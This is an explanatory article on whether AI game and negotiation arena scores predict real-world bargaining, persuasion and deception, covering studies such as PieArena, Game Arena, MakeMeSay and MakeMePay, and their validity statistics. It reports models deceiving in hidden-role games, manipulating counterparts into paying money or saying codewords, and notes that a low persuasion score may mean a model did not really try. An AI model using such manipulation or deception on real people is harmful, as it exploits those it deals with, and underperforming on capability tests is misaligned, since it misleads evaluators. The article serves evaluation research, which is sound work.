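# Does performance in AI game and negotiation arenas predict real-world strategy, negotiation and persuasion?

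## What are model-against-model arenas, and what are their scores taken to show?

In a model-against-model arena, AI agents play, bargain or argue with one another and earn scores from the outcomes. Most of the agents are large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some arenas use chess or poker, while others use everyday activities such as haggling over a price or talking someone into something. Researchers and companies rank models by the results, and readers often take the ranking as a measure of how well a model would negotiate with, persuade or deceive a person.

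In an early example, *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) had four models bargain with each other, with each ordered pair playing each game 60 times. They found GPT-4 the best negotiator overall. Newer arenas are much larger. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform on Kaggle, Google's site for data-science contests, where models have played 900,000 hands of poker and about 31,500 games of Werewolf.

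Researchers build these arenas mainly because ordinary benchmarks become less useful over time. A benchmark is usually a fixed set of questions with known answers. Once the strongest models get nearly all of them right, the test no longer distinguishes between those models, and the questions may also leak into the next model's training data. A match against another model has no answer key and gets harder as models improve. *Game Reasoning Arena* (Cipolina-Kun, Nezhurina and Jitsev, 2025) adds that games require planning and anticipating an adversary, often with incomplete information, which quizzes rarely do.

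### A bargaining match, from instructions to payoff

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) takes its scenarios from MBA negotiation courses. In the simplest scenario it uses to rank models, two models play a homeowner and a contractor haggling over the price of a job. Each model's private instructions include what it gets if there is no deal, known as its BATNA, or best alternative to a negotiated agreement.

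In an invented example, a seller has an offer of 100 from someone else, and a buyer could get the same thing elsewhere for 140. Both would therefore accept any price between 100 and 140, a range called the zone of possible agreement, but neither knows the other's limit. They exchange free-form messages for up to six rounds and settle at 125. Each then writes out the final terms in a fixed format, and software checks that the two versions match and converts them into payoffs.

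A party's surplus is its gain over its BATNA, so the seller's surplus is 25 and the buyer's is 15. The total pie is the sum of the two, 40. A pie share is one party's fraction of that total, here 62.5% for the seller and 37.5% for the buyer. At a price of 130, the seller would have had 75% of the same 40. If the talks had failed, each party would have taken its BATNA and had a surplus of zero.

The total pie can grow when the parties negotiate more than one issue, but not when they negotiate only the price. In another PieArena scenario, an inventor licenses a product to a firm, and the two disagree about how likely regulators are to approve it. If the firm puts the chance at 10% and the inventor at 60%, a bonus of 100 payable on approval has an expected cost of 10 to the firm and an expected value of 60 to the inventor. If the inventor then accepts 30 less upfront in exchange for the bonus,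 the firm gains 20 and the inventor gains 30, each by its own estimate.

A negotiator can be good at increasing the total value of a deal or at claiming a large share of it, and arenas can measure both. Zhu and colleagues use mirror-play, which pairs a model with a copy of itself, to measure how much of the possible value the two copies find together. They use cross-play, which pairs different models, to see which model takes more. Their leaderboard ranks models by their share of the value in cross-play.

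### Persuasion and hidden-role games

OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, the safety report for a model released in early 2025, describes two persuasion games. In MakeMeSay, a manipulator is given a codeword such as "crate" and must get its counterpart to say it before the manipulator does. The counterpart learns of the game only at the end, when it may guess the codeword. If it guesses correctly, the manipulator does not win. In MakeMePay, a model playing a con artist tries to get a payment from another model, which has been told that it has $100 and should be rational with the money.

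In both games, OpenAI used its older GPT-4o to play the person to be persuaded. GPT-4.5 got a payment in 57% of its 1,000 conversations, the highest rate of any model in the comparison. But its strategy was to ask for only two or three dollars, and another OpenAI system, deep research, got a larger share of the available money. Which of the two ranks higher therefore depends on whether one measures how often a model gets a payment or how much money it gets.

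Werewolf, also known as Mafia, is a hidden-role game. In the Game Arena version, eight models play, and two of them are secretly werewolves. Each night the werewolves pick a player to eliminate, while a "seer" checks one player's identity and a "doctor" protects someone. By day the survivors argue openly and vote one player out. The villagers win if they vote out both werewolves, and the werewolves win if they survive until they make up half the remaining players. A model playing a werewolf therefore has to keep up a lie for several rounds while other players look for liars.

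### From match results to a ranking

Thirteen models that have all met each other in several roles produce a table of results that nobody can read at a glance, so arenas usually compress it into one number per model. The standard way of doing this goes back to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who in 1952 proposed giving each competitor a skill number and letting the chance of a win depend only on the difference between two of them:

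chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(skill of A − skill of B))

A model has a 50% chance of beating an opponent with the same skill number, a 73% chance if its number is 1 higher, and an 88% chance if it is 2 higher. A computer searches for the skill numbers that make the actual results most probable. Chess's Elo ratings use the same curve on a stretched scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. In Game Arena's chess contest, Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 1325 and OpenAI's o3 reached 1009. On the usual Elo scale, that 316-point gap gives Gemini an expected score of about 86%.

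Zhu and colleagues adapted the scoring formula for bargaining. Their version predicts each model's share of the pie instead of a win or a loss, so taking 70% counts for more than taking 55%. It also corrects for who speaks first and who plays which role. In the homeowner-and-contractor scenario, OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest skill of the models tested, 0.46 above the reference model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. With roles and speaking order evened out, the formula predicts that GPT-5 would take about 61% of the pie against Gemini. But the better role added 0.48, so if Gemini had that role, the formula predicts a roughly even split.

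The formula uses only differences between skill numbers, so adding 5 to all of them would leave every prediction unchanged, and researchers have to choose where to put zero. Zhu and colleagues set Gemini 2.5 Flash at zero, while Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used whichever model came last in chess. A skill of 0.46 or a rating of 1325 therefore describes a position within one pool of opponents, and can't be compared with human skill unless people have played in that pool too. Chess is a partial exception because the chess program Stockfish can play at many levels of known strength, and the Game Arena team used it to place models roughly on an outside rating list. Haggling and lying have no equivalent program. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) partly fills this gap by entering nine language models in a market alongside fixed negotiating programs, some hand-designed and some machine-learned.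 Fixed programs are a steadier reference than a pool that changes with every new release, but they still don't show how the models compare with people.

A model's score also depends on which opponents are in the pool. A single skill number works only if, when A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, A tends to beat C by a larger margin. Game Arena's poker results don't fit this pattern. GPT-5 mini finished last by a wide margin, yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents but finished third in chips won because its wins were so large. It won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, and without that opponent its overall result would probably have been closer to average.

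### What people conclude from the scores

A rank claim is a claim that model A is better than model B. Zhu and colleagues make one when they call GPT-5 the "clear winner" on single-issue bargaining. Enough matches will settle such a claim within the arena, but it becomes less certain as the skill is described more broadly, from "haggling over one price" to "negotiation" to "strategy". In PieArena, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 ranked first of thirteen when negotiating several issues and eleventh when negotiating only price. Gemini 3 Pro led Game Arena's tables for chess and Werewolf but came eighth of ten in poker.

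A level claim holds that a model is at least as good as some group of people. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) notes that earlier Werewolf ratings only compare models with each other, and it sets out to add a human comparison. It concludes that language models are better than humans at deceiving in such games. The study compared 35 Mafia games among copies of GPT-4o with 28 games among online crowd workers. GPT-4-Turbo read the transcripts and guessed who the two mafia players were. It got at least one right in 52% of the model transcripts and 59% of the human ones. Random guessing would have achieved 38% and 40%, so the models' advantage relative to chance is about four percentage points. The two sets of transcripts also read very differently, because the models' messages averaged 110 words and the humans' averaged six. These results are thin support for a claim about deceiving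 people, especially since no human tried to catch a model. PieArena's level claim, that a leading model matches or exceeds trained business students, is at least based on students who negotiated with the model themselves.

A threshold claim places a model above or below the level of risk considered dangerous. In the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), for example, xAI reports that Grok 4.20 won 8% of its MakeMeSay games against Grok 3 Mini, a smaller model, and concludes that Grok 4.20 did not pose significant risks from advanced persuasion. The reasoning is that the game is a particularly simple test of manipulation, so a model that does badly at it is unlikely to be a dangerous manipulator. OpenAI had earlier rated GPT-4.5 a "medium" persuasion risk, listing MakeMeSay and MakeMePay as the tests, and GPT-4.5 won 72% of its MakeMeSay games. The two win rates are not directly comparable because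 the victims were different models. xAI reports no human baseline for the game, and its card gives no win rate that would have counted as dangerous.

Persuasion benchmarks can identify the same method as best but give very different success rates for it. *A Thousand Faces* (2026), a benchmark whose simulated persuadees have more elaborate psychological backgrounds, compares three ways of prompting the same persuader, the Chinese model DeepSeek. With DeepSeek also playing the persuadee, one method did best on the new benchmark and on three older ones, but it succeeded 37% of the time on the new benchmark and 89 to 100% of the time on the others.

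### Between winning in the arena and doing it in the world

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues write that the capabilities their games demand are "directly applicable to real-world decision-making under uncertainty", and they mention financial strategy, supply-chain planning and disaster response. Their experiments use only chess, poker and Werewolf. An ability shown in these games carries over to those settings only if it holds up when several conditions change at once.

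The most obvious change is the counterpart. Bianchi and colleagues found that a model could raise its payoff by 20% against GPT-4 by pretending to be desperate. This may be a sound bargaining tactic or may only exploit a weakness in GPT-4, and matches against GPT-4 alone cannot show which. The same doubt applies to any test with a single fixed counterpart. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), for instance, scores every persuader on how far it shifts one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, so a persuader could score well with arguments that work mainly on that model.

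The models also have no real money at stake. The mark's 100 dollars in MakeMePay exist only in its prompt, and a model that overpays a contractor loses nothing. People with their own money at risk can ask a friend, check a claim or walk out, though I would not assume that this always makes them harder targets.

Real people can also be lonely, frightened or tired, and OpenAI notes that the influence operations it has detected often involve "repeated exposure or emotional reliance". An arena score can overstate or understate how much a model would influence them.

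Arena contests are also short. A PieArena negotiation lasts at most six rounds, and xAI stops MakeMeSay after 15 turns. Small differences in length can change a score. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, average persuasion gains were no higher than 0.23 with one round, while the strongest persuader averaged 1.27 with three. Real campaigns can run for months, and OpenAI lists personalisation, distribution at scale and presentation over time among the factors its own tests of persuasive skill leave out.

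Finally, arenas differ from real negotiations in their goals. An arena needs a single payoff, and its designers have to tell the models to pursue it. The Game Arena team instructed its poker players to maximise expected winnings because a model might otherwise reasonably play to protect its bankroll or to entertain. Few people who send an agent to negotiate can state their goal so precisely. A homeowner wants a low price, but also decent work and a contractor who will still be reachable next winter. Zhu and colleagues list such ambiguous preferences among the things PieArena does not yet cover. In the persuasion games, models are told to manipulate, so a high score reflects what a model can do when asked and does not show whether it would manipulate anyone unasked. A low score could mean that the model lacked the ability or that it did not really try.

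## What would show that an arena score predicts anything outside the arena?

Arena researchers can borrow two terms that psychologists use to judge tests of people. Criterion validity is how well a score predicts the real outcome it stands for. For an arena where models haggle over prices, that outcome might be how much money each model saves its users when it haggles with human sellers. Convergent validity is how well different tests of the same supposed ability agree. Two bargaining arenas have it if they rank the same models in roughly the same order.

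Convergent validity is easier to check, because it requires only more matches between models, but it is weaker evidence. Two arenas could agree perfectly because the counterparts in both are language models with the same weakness. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) adds the condition that tests of one ability should correlate more with each other than with tests of other abilities, which psychologists call discriminant validity. If a bargaining arena ranks models much as a mathematics benchmark does, it may mostly measure the models' general capability.

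### The ideal study

To test whether a bargaining arena predicts results with people, researchers would score many models in the arena, from weak to strong. Each model would then negotiate with, say, 50 people who have their own money at stake. The researchers would assign people to models at random, so that no model gets easier opponents, and average each model's results.

That gives two orderings of the same models, one from the arena and one from people. The usual way to compare them is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. The researchers should choose which outcome to measure in advance, since money saved and deals closed may produce different orders. They should also check whether the arena predicts that outcome any better than an ordinary knowledge test, which costs far less to run.

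Zhu and colleagues ranked 13 models in PieArena but tested only GPT-5 against people, so their data can't show whether higher-ranked models also do better against people.

### How many models, and how many people?

Luck affects both measurements, and this makes the correlation look smaller than it is. The size of the effect depends on each measure's reliability, which is the correlation one would expect between two complete repeats of the measurement:

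observed r = true r × √(reliability of arena score × reliability of human outcome)

Suppose the true correlation between arena scores and results with people is 0.6. It is easy to run many matches between models, so the arena score might have a reliability of 0.9, while the results with people might have a reliability of only 0.6. The study would then tend to find a correlation of 0.6 × √(0.9 × 0.6), or about 0.44.

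More sessions per model make the human results more reliable. Suppose the models' true average pie shares have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and any one model's share varies from negotiation to negotiation with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 10 people per model, the reliability is 0.29. It rises to 0.67 with 50 people and 0.89 with 200.

Comparing only the top models shrinks the correlation further. Height predicts success at basketball fairly well in the general population and much less well among professionals, who are nearly all tall. If u is the spread of arena scores in the chosen group divided by the spread in the full field, then:

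r in the chosen group = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

If the true correlation is 0.6 and the group is half as spread out as the full field, the correlation falls to 0.35. Including the unreliability described earlier lowers it to 0.26. The actual figure would be slightly lower still, because luck accounts for more of the differences when models are closer together.

Which of these correlations matters depends on how the score will be used. Someone choosing among this month's three best models needs the correlation among top models. A study that includes very weak models will find a higher correlation, partly because a model that can't follow the instructions fails both in the arena and with people.

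A correlation across a small number of models can also arise by chance. If arena scores predict nothing outside the arena, the correlation in a study of n models still varies around zero with a standard error of about 1/√(n − 1). With 15 models the standard error is 0.27, so about one study in twenty would produce a correlation above 0.51 or below −0.51.

Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a correlation if it exists. If the true correlation is 0.6 and the measures are perfectly reliable, that takes about 20 models, or 1,000 human sessions at 50 per model. If unreliable measures lower the observed correlation to 0.44, it takes about 38 models and 1,900 sessions. Even if a study of 20 models found a correlation of exactly 0.6, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.8.

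These figures are optimistic in one respect, because they treat the models as independent. Models from one company share training data and methods, so twenty models from five companies provide less information than twenty independent ones.

Smaller studies can still refute strong claims. If an arena ranks model A far above model B, but B does clearly better when each is tested with 200 people, the arena's order is wrong for that pair.

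### Rankings and levels can come apart

A high correlation supports a claim about how the models rank, but not about their level compared with people. The table shows two invented sets of four models, with each model's average share of the pie against the other three and against people.

| Model | Set 1: against models | Set 1: against people | Set 2: against models | Set 2: against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
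| A | 65% | 45% | 52% | 50% |
| B | 55% | 35% | 51% | 49% |
| C | 45% | 25% | 49% | 52% |
| D | 35% | 15% | 48% | 51% |

In set 1, the models rank in the same order in the arena and against people, a rank correlation of 1, but every model scores 20 points lower against people. Models A and B look like winners in the arena, but people beat both. In set 2, every arena score is within three points of the human result, but the rank correlation is −0.6. A buyer who picked the arena's winner from set 2 would get the third-best model against people, though it would score only two points below the best.

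When models negotiate with each other over a pie, their shares always average 50%, however good or bad the models are. Testing a level claim, or a threshold claim about danger to people, therefore requires matches against people. A level claim can be tested with fewer models than a rank claim, because even one model can be compared with a group of people, but the result applies only to the models tested.

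### How ordinary benchmarks do on these tests

Researchers have run studies of roughly this design on ordinary benchmarks, which need no human sessions. Desai, Truong and colleagues (*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, 2026) collected the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight benchmarks whose rankings were unreliable. They grouped the rest by the concept each is supposed to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal of harmful requests, and checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked the models alike.

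Benchmarks of the same capability mostly agreed with one another. But reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with each other, so they have convergent validity without much discriminant validity. Safety benchmarks agreed less. Correlations among refusal benchmarks, and among bias benchmarks, were often close to zero or negative.

The bias benchmark BBQ shows how a test can measure the wrong thing. In one question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy scores correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

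Desai and colleagues' most relevant finding for arenas is that, in a subset of benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted agreement better than a shared concept did, with coefficients of 0.28 and 0.14. When they divided the benchmarks only by whether a language model was the judge, a shared concept no longer helped predict agreement. The study included no arenas, since every task was a single question and answer. But a language model plays the counterpart in nearly all arenas, and that shared method alone could produce some of the agreement between them.

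Desai and colleagues don't call the safety benchmarks badly made. "Bias" may cover several separate tendencies, in which case good tests of it would disagree. The same could be true of "negotiation" or "deception", and a single ranking for either would then be a mistake, however accurate the measurements. *BenchBrowser* (2026) reports that even test items on the same narrow topic sometimes rank models in a different order, and occasionally in reverse.

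In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested the criterion validity of four well-known common-sense tests. They gave 23 models these tests, then eight tasks that should depend on common sense, such as working out what someone falsely believes or whether a sequence of physical events is plausible. They also checked whether adding the common-sense scores to model size and scores on three unrelated tests improved predictions for a family of models left out of the calculation.

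The scores helped most in predicting results on false beliefs and physical plausibility. They helped unevenly with several other tasks and predicted results on sarcasm poorly. Removing or rewording bad questions in the four tests did not make them more predictive. Making an arena scenario more realistic or polished may not make it more predictive either. The eight tasks were themselves multiple-choice tests on text, so predicting results on them was easier than using an arena score to predict how a model will negotiate with a person.

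### Two replications of a negotiation benchmark

In 2024 Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues published a benchmark based on a classroom exercise in which six parties negotiate five issues in a construction project. Each party has private scores for the options and a minimum score it will accept. A deal succeeds if it meets the minimum of at least five parties, including the two with a veto. Copies of one model play all six parties, which makes this a form of mirror-play.

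Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation Through Scoreable Games*, reran the scoreable-games benchmark with more models and concluded that comparisons between models were ambiguous. In the base game, Qwen2.5-72B reached a successful deal 85% of the time and Mistral-Small 80%. In another game, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 80% of the time and Mistral-Small never did, while in a third Mistral-Small was ahead, 40% to 30%. With 20 runs per game, the five- and ten-point gaps could easily be luck, but the 80-point gap could not. The results therefore show that Mistral-Small fails badly at one game, but not which model is the better negotiator.

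The prompt also mattered. Pollo and colleagues tried 16 versions, which switched parts of the models' step-by-step reasoning on or off. GPT-4o mini's success rate ranged from 5% to 65%, while Qwen's stayed between 80% and 95%. The size of Qwen's lead therefore depended heavily on a choice that has nothing to do with negotiating. In the base game, a simple program with no conversation, in which each party in turn adjusts the deal until it meets its own minimum, succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-4o mini.

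A second replication raises a more basic doubt, about whether negotiating improves the result at all. *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (García, Hájková and colleagues, 2025) had the lead party read the rules and propose a final deal without hearing from anyone. With GPT-4o mini this worked 90% of the time, compared with 80% when all six parties negotiated. The original figure comes from only ten games, so the difference means little, but the talking didn't help much.

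This is because the lead party can work out most of what it needs to know from the rules. A party called the Environmental League, for example, will obviously want less damage to wildlife. The other parties also don't really vote, because the software accepts a deal on behalf of any party whose minimum the deal meets. García and colleagues suggest that the game mainly measures whether a model can guess a compromise and follow the required format. Researchers could run the same check on other arenas by removing the counterpart and seeing whether the score falls. The check costs little to run and needs no human participants.

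### A yardstick from hiring

It is fairer to compare arena scores with the simulations employers use to choose staff than to expect a perfect correlation, which can't be expected of any test. In a work sample, an applicant does part of the job under observation. In an assessment centre, assessors rate applicants on several exercises, often including role-plays. Like an arena, both use a short, artificial performance as a substitute for a long, real one.

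For years, the standard correlations with later job performance were 0.54 for work samples and 0.37 for assessment centres, from a 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues lowered them to 0.33 and 0.29 in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022). In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), they raised the figure for assessment centres to 0.33 because supervisors' ratings of managers were less reliable than they had assumed. The best predictor on their list was the structured interview, at 0.42.

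A correlation of 0.33 is modest. If scores and performance both follow bell curves, the higher scorer of two random applicants is the better worker about 61% of the time. The correlation also varies between settings, and Sackett and colleagues estimate that for work samples it is below 0.21 in about one setting in ten.

Much of the drop from the 1998 figures comes from a change in how researchers correct for comparing only top performers. Employers see job performance only for the people they hired, so researchers adjust the correlation upwards to estimate what it would be among all applicants. Sackett and colleagues argue that the adjustments in earlier summaries were too large. About 80% of the studies tested existing employees, whose scores are usually almost as spread out as applicants' scores, but the summaries used large adjustments taken from studies of applicants.

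Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025) argue in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"* that the new ranking is misleading because it adjusts some predictors and not others. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025) reply in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation* that most of the objections have little to do with their principle of leaving a figure unadjusted when the evidence for an adjustment is weak. If Bobko and colleagues are right, the true figure for work samples may be higher than 0.33.

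An arena could predict better than a work sample does, because models differ from each other more than applicants for one job do, and researchers can average a model's results over hundreds of people instead of relying on one supervisor's opinion. It could also predict worse, because a work sample tests the applicant on the job's own tasks, while most arenas replace the human counterpart with a model. If an arena predicted results with people as well as a work sample predicts job performance, a study would need about 70 models to have an 80% chance of detecting the relationship. At 50 human sessions per model, that is 3,500 sessions.

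## Do negotiation results between models hold up against people?

Some researchers have people negotiate with models. Others have people negotiate only with people and models only with models, then compare the deals. Separate groups are easier to study, but they can't show how a model would do against a person, because a tactic that works on another copy of the model may fail on a human. PieArena, a bargaining arena by Zhu and colleagues, has both kinds of data and a leaderboard, so it comes closest to showing whether results between models hold up against people.

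### GPT-5 against business students

Zhu and colleagues screened 326 chat models for reliability and basic negotiating ability. Only 149 walked away every time when no deal could suit both sides, and 20 of those then completed a multi-issue negotiation correctly in all six attempts. After removing unstable models and near-duplicates and adding new releases, the researchers had 13 models, which produced more than 25,000 transcripts. Business students took part in another 167 sessions, 23 between two students and 144 between a student and GPT-5.

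The models played in two modes. In the plain mode, a model saw only its instructions and the conversation. In the planning mode, it also wrote two private notes before each message, one on what the other side seemed to want and one on what to try next. Planning helped weaker models a lot but the strongest ones little.

The price negotiation with students was over a property sale with $200,000 of surplus to divide. In the 68 sessions in the main analysis, GPT-5 took an average of 60.3% of the surplus (95% confidence interval about 56% to 65%). It took 58.1% in plain mode and 62.4% with planning, a difference that could be due to chance.

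Students were always the sellers in the property sale, so some of GPT-5's lead may come from being the buyer. In the homeowner-and-contractor negotiation, the better role alone produces a split of about 62 to 38 between equally skilled models. The role advantage in the property sale may be smaller, or it may favour sellers. Nobody ran the sale with two students or two models, so there is no result between evenly matched negotiators to compare with GPT-5's 60%.

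The 68 sessions also leave out failed talks. Seven of the 89 completed sessions ended without a deal, and the researchers chose their 68 from the 82 that succeeded, to balance who spoke first and which mode GPT-5 used. If failures count as zero and the 68 are typical of all the deals, GPT-5 still averaged about 56% of the available money, well ahead of the students' average of about 37%.

The students also may not have tried hard to get a good price. Completing a deal entered them in a $200 lottery, but a better price earned them no extra money, so they had a reason to settle. Zhu and colleagues reply that a review of 74 experiments found that paying by results made no substantial difference to average behaviour in bargaining. They add that the students received individual feedback and had to analyse their own performance for the course. They also cite research in which trained students did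 about as well as professional negotiators.

The second exercise was a hiring negotiation over seven issues. Here the researchers randomly assigned the roles of recruiter and candidate, and GPT-5 always used planning. The students had just been coached in this type of negotiation. In 40 balanced sessions, again all successful deals, GPT-5 took 46.2% of the pie and the students took 53.8%. The difference is not statistically significant, and the interval for GPT-5's share runs from about 37% to 56%, so GPT-5 could be clearly worse than these students or slightly better. Zhu and colleagues conclude only that they found no evidence of a medium-sized or larger difference.

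GPT-5's scores against other models, in similar negotiations, show how far an arena result carried over for this one model:

| Type of negotiation | GPT-5's share against models | GPT-5's share against students |
|---|---|---|
| Price only, plain mode | 63.1% | 58.1% |
| Price only, with planning | 60.3% | 62.4% |
| Several issues, with planning | 60.3% | 46.2% |

The scenarios don't match exactly. The price figures against models come from the homeowner-contractor case, and the multi-issue figure against models pools the hiring case with a licensing case. But GPT-5 did about as well against students as against models when only the price was at stake, and about 14 points worse when there were several issues. Its 60.3% share against other models lies outside the confidence interval for its share against students. Coaching may explain part of the drop, and so may the setting, since the hiring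 exercise was a take-home assignment, where outside help is harder to rule out than in a classroom. Or people may be stronger opponents than models when there are several issues to trade.

The study supports the claim that GPT-5, a model from August 2025, was at least the equal of students at one school on price, with the reservation about roles, and roughly their equal on hiring. It did not test whether the leaderboard's order holds against people, although a fairly small experiment could have partly tested this. With planning, OpenAI's o4-mini took only 31% of the pie from other models in multi-issue negotiations, about half of GPT-5's share. If the gap were similar against people, 40 sessions with o4-mini would very probably have been enough to reveal it.

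*PieArena language agents negotiating against Yale MBAs*, the researchers' announcement on the forum LessWrong, makes a stronger claim than the paper. It describes agents that "outperform trained Yale MBAs". The price result fits that description better than the hiring result does, but only 28 of the 68 students in the price analysis said they were taking an MBA. Most of the others were in other business programmes or left the question blank.

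### People and models in separate groups

PieArena's sessions between two students allow a comparison with more models, but they test a different ability. Zhu and colleagues measured how much of the maximum total pie each pair found in a job-offer exercise. Pairs of students averaged 87%. Two copies of GPT-5 averaged 96%, and two copies of Gemini 3 Pro and two copies of Grok 4 also did significantly better than the students. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 80%, which was significantly worse.

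Yet in plain mode, Claude Opus 4.5 took a larger share of the pie than any other model when it negotiated several issues against other models. A model can therefore do worse than people when negotiating with a copy of itself and still rank first among models. Neither result shows how large a share it would get when negotiating with a student.

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked at how groups reach their totals. They recruited 216 people to trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player started with ten chips of each colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, but players valued the other colours differently and knew only their own values. If a blue chip was worth 20 cents to one player and 90 cents to another, both gained when the second bought it for a green chip. Players took turns proposing trades,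 nine per game, and were paid what they gained.

The researchers then gave the same starting positions to groups of language models (GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro) and to groups of purpose-built programs called Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent keeps a list of values the other players might place on their chips, with a probability for each. Whenever someone accepts or rejects a trade, the agent crosses off the values that don't fit that choice. On its turn, it proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

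In the three-colour version, groups of people achieved 59% of the largest possible total gain and language models up to 62%. The Bayesian agents did best, reaching 74 to 80% across versions. People and GPT-4o reached similar totals but traded differently. GPT-4o proposed cautious trades that left the other players much of the gain, and the other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted. People proposed trades that looked fairer by ordinary standards, but other people rejected them more often.

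Qian and colleagues did not mix the groups, so the similar totals are weak evidence about how the groups would do against each other. In mixed games, GPT-4o's cautious offers could have increased its human partners' gains at its own expense. The Bayesian agents might also have done worse, because they assume that a player will accept any trade with a positive gain, and people often refuse a small gain that seems unfair.

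A difference in totals is also hard to interpret. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models play both sides of a house sale from an earlier experiment with people, 100 times each. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. The median human deal was at the midpoint, $230,000. The median for GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini was $225,000, which gives the buyer the whole surplus, and the medians for the other two models were $226,300 and $228,500.

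We can't tell from these prices alone whether a model negotiates well or badly, because copies of the same model play both sides. At $225,000, the buyer has done as well as it could and the seller has gained nothing. Shah and colleagues give some reason to blame the sellers, since several models disclosed their lowest acceptable price early, against instructions. A person buying from such a model could expect a bargain, but it is much less clear how a person selling to it would fare.

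Shah and colleagues also compared how people and models make concessions. They fitted each side's offers to a curve:

offer at turn x = d + b × tanh(ax − c)

In the S-shaped curve that describes a negotiator's offers, d is the level around which the offers move, b is half the total distance the negotiator moves, a is how abruptly it moves, and c is when it moves. The rigidity index, 1 − 1.32/(|a| × T), where T is the number of rounds, is close to 1 if a negotiator makes its concessions in one short burst and otherwise holds firm, and close to 0 if it concedes steadily. Human buyers scored 0.64 and human sellers 0.72. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.58 as a seller but only 0.008 as a buyer.

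The settlement prices are stronger evidence than these curves, because the negotiations lasted only five or six turns on average and a curve with four adjustable parameters can fit almost any sequence of offers that short. Shah and colleagues also ran versions with different alternatives and time pressure for each side. When the models also had information about the house and its market, GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000 in all six versions, whether the seller's position was strong or weak. A skilled negotiator would probably adjust to these changes, but the human data cover only the original version.

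Shah and colleagues conclude that negotiating ability doesn't improve with better models, but four small models from one company are too little evidence for that. PieArena's results suggest that it does improve. When price was the only issue, GPT-5 averaged 63% of the value being divided against other models, while the older GPT-4.1 averaged 52%.

Kirshner, Pan and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for supply chains in *Talking terms*. Models played a supplier and a retailer who bargained over a wholesale price and an order quantity without knowing how much customers would buy. The human results came from an experiment that Davis and Hyndman published in 2021, according to *AI exhibits human-like bargaining behavior*, an account by the warehouse-equipment company Interlake Mecalux. The models bargained much as people had, except that they reached a deal more often, which could make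 supply chains more efficient but also divide the profits less equally. Again, none of the people in the comparison bargained with a model.

### When people know they are bargaining with a machine

In another supply-chain study, *Haggling with a Bot* (2026), Chen and Huang had people play retailers and negotiate with a language model as their supplier. According to a review of earlier work in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), the deals in most conditions resembled those that two people usually reach. But the model got higher wholesale prices when the retailer bore the cost of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange formal offers but not talk. The model's advantage therefore depended on the rules of the negotiation, and an arena with one fixed set of rules would not show this.

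People may also treat a machine differently from a person, whatever the machine does. Fu and colleagues tested this with 78 people in a laboratory in Osaka. Two players had to divide 100 points. One made an offer, and if the other refused, the roles switched, for up to three stages. Each extra stage cut the first player's payoff to 60% of what it would have been and the second player's to 40%. A third of the participants played against each other, and the rest knew they were playing against GPT-5.4.

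People opened by offering an average of 41.7 points to another person and 38.2 to GPT-5.4. They proposed an equal split in 27 of 130 opening offers to people and 9 of 130 to the model. They accepted offers below 50 points about as often from people (85%) as from the model (86%).

The lower offers to GPT-5.4 don't necessarily reflect hostility or a tougher strategy. Fu and colleagues told these participants that the model's points would not count towards anyone's payment, so generosity would have benefited nobody. In a third condition, a participant's pay could depend on what a model had earned against somebody else. People then accepted 98% of the model's low offers, although their own opening offers hardly changed, at 38.3 points. The researchers think people were reluctant to reject offers when doing so might cost another person money. But participants weren't told this directly and would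 have had to infer it from the payment rule.

This third condition is closer to practice because real negotiating agents act for a person or a company. The size of the penalty for being a machine then depends on whether people still bargain harder when they know the agent represents someone.

*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) separated the effect of being labelled an AI from the effect of behaving like one. Its 2,234 participants played in groups of three, in which any two players could agree on how to divide 12 points and leave out the third. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, but every player was human. Players didn't know how they were labelled on the others' screens, so they had no reason to change their behaviour to match.

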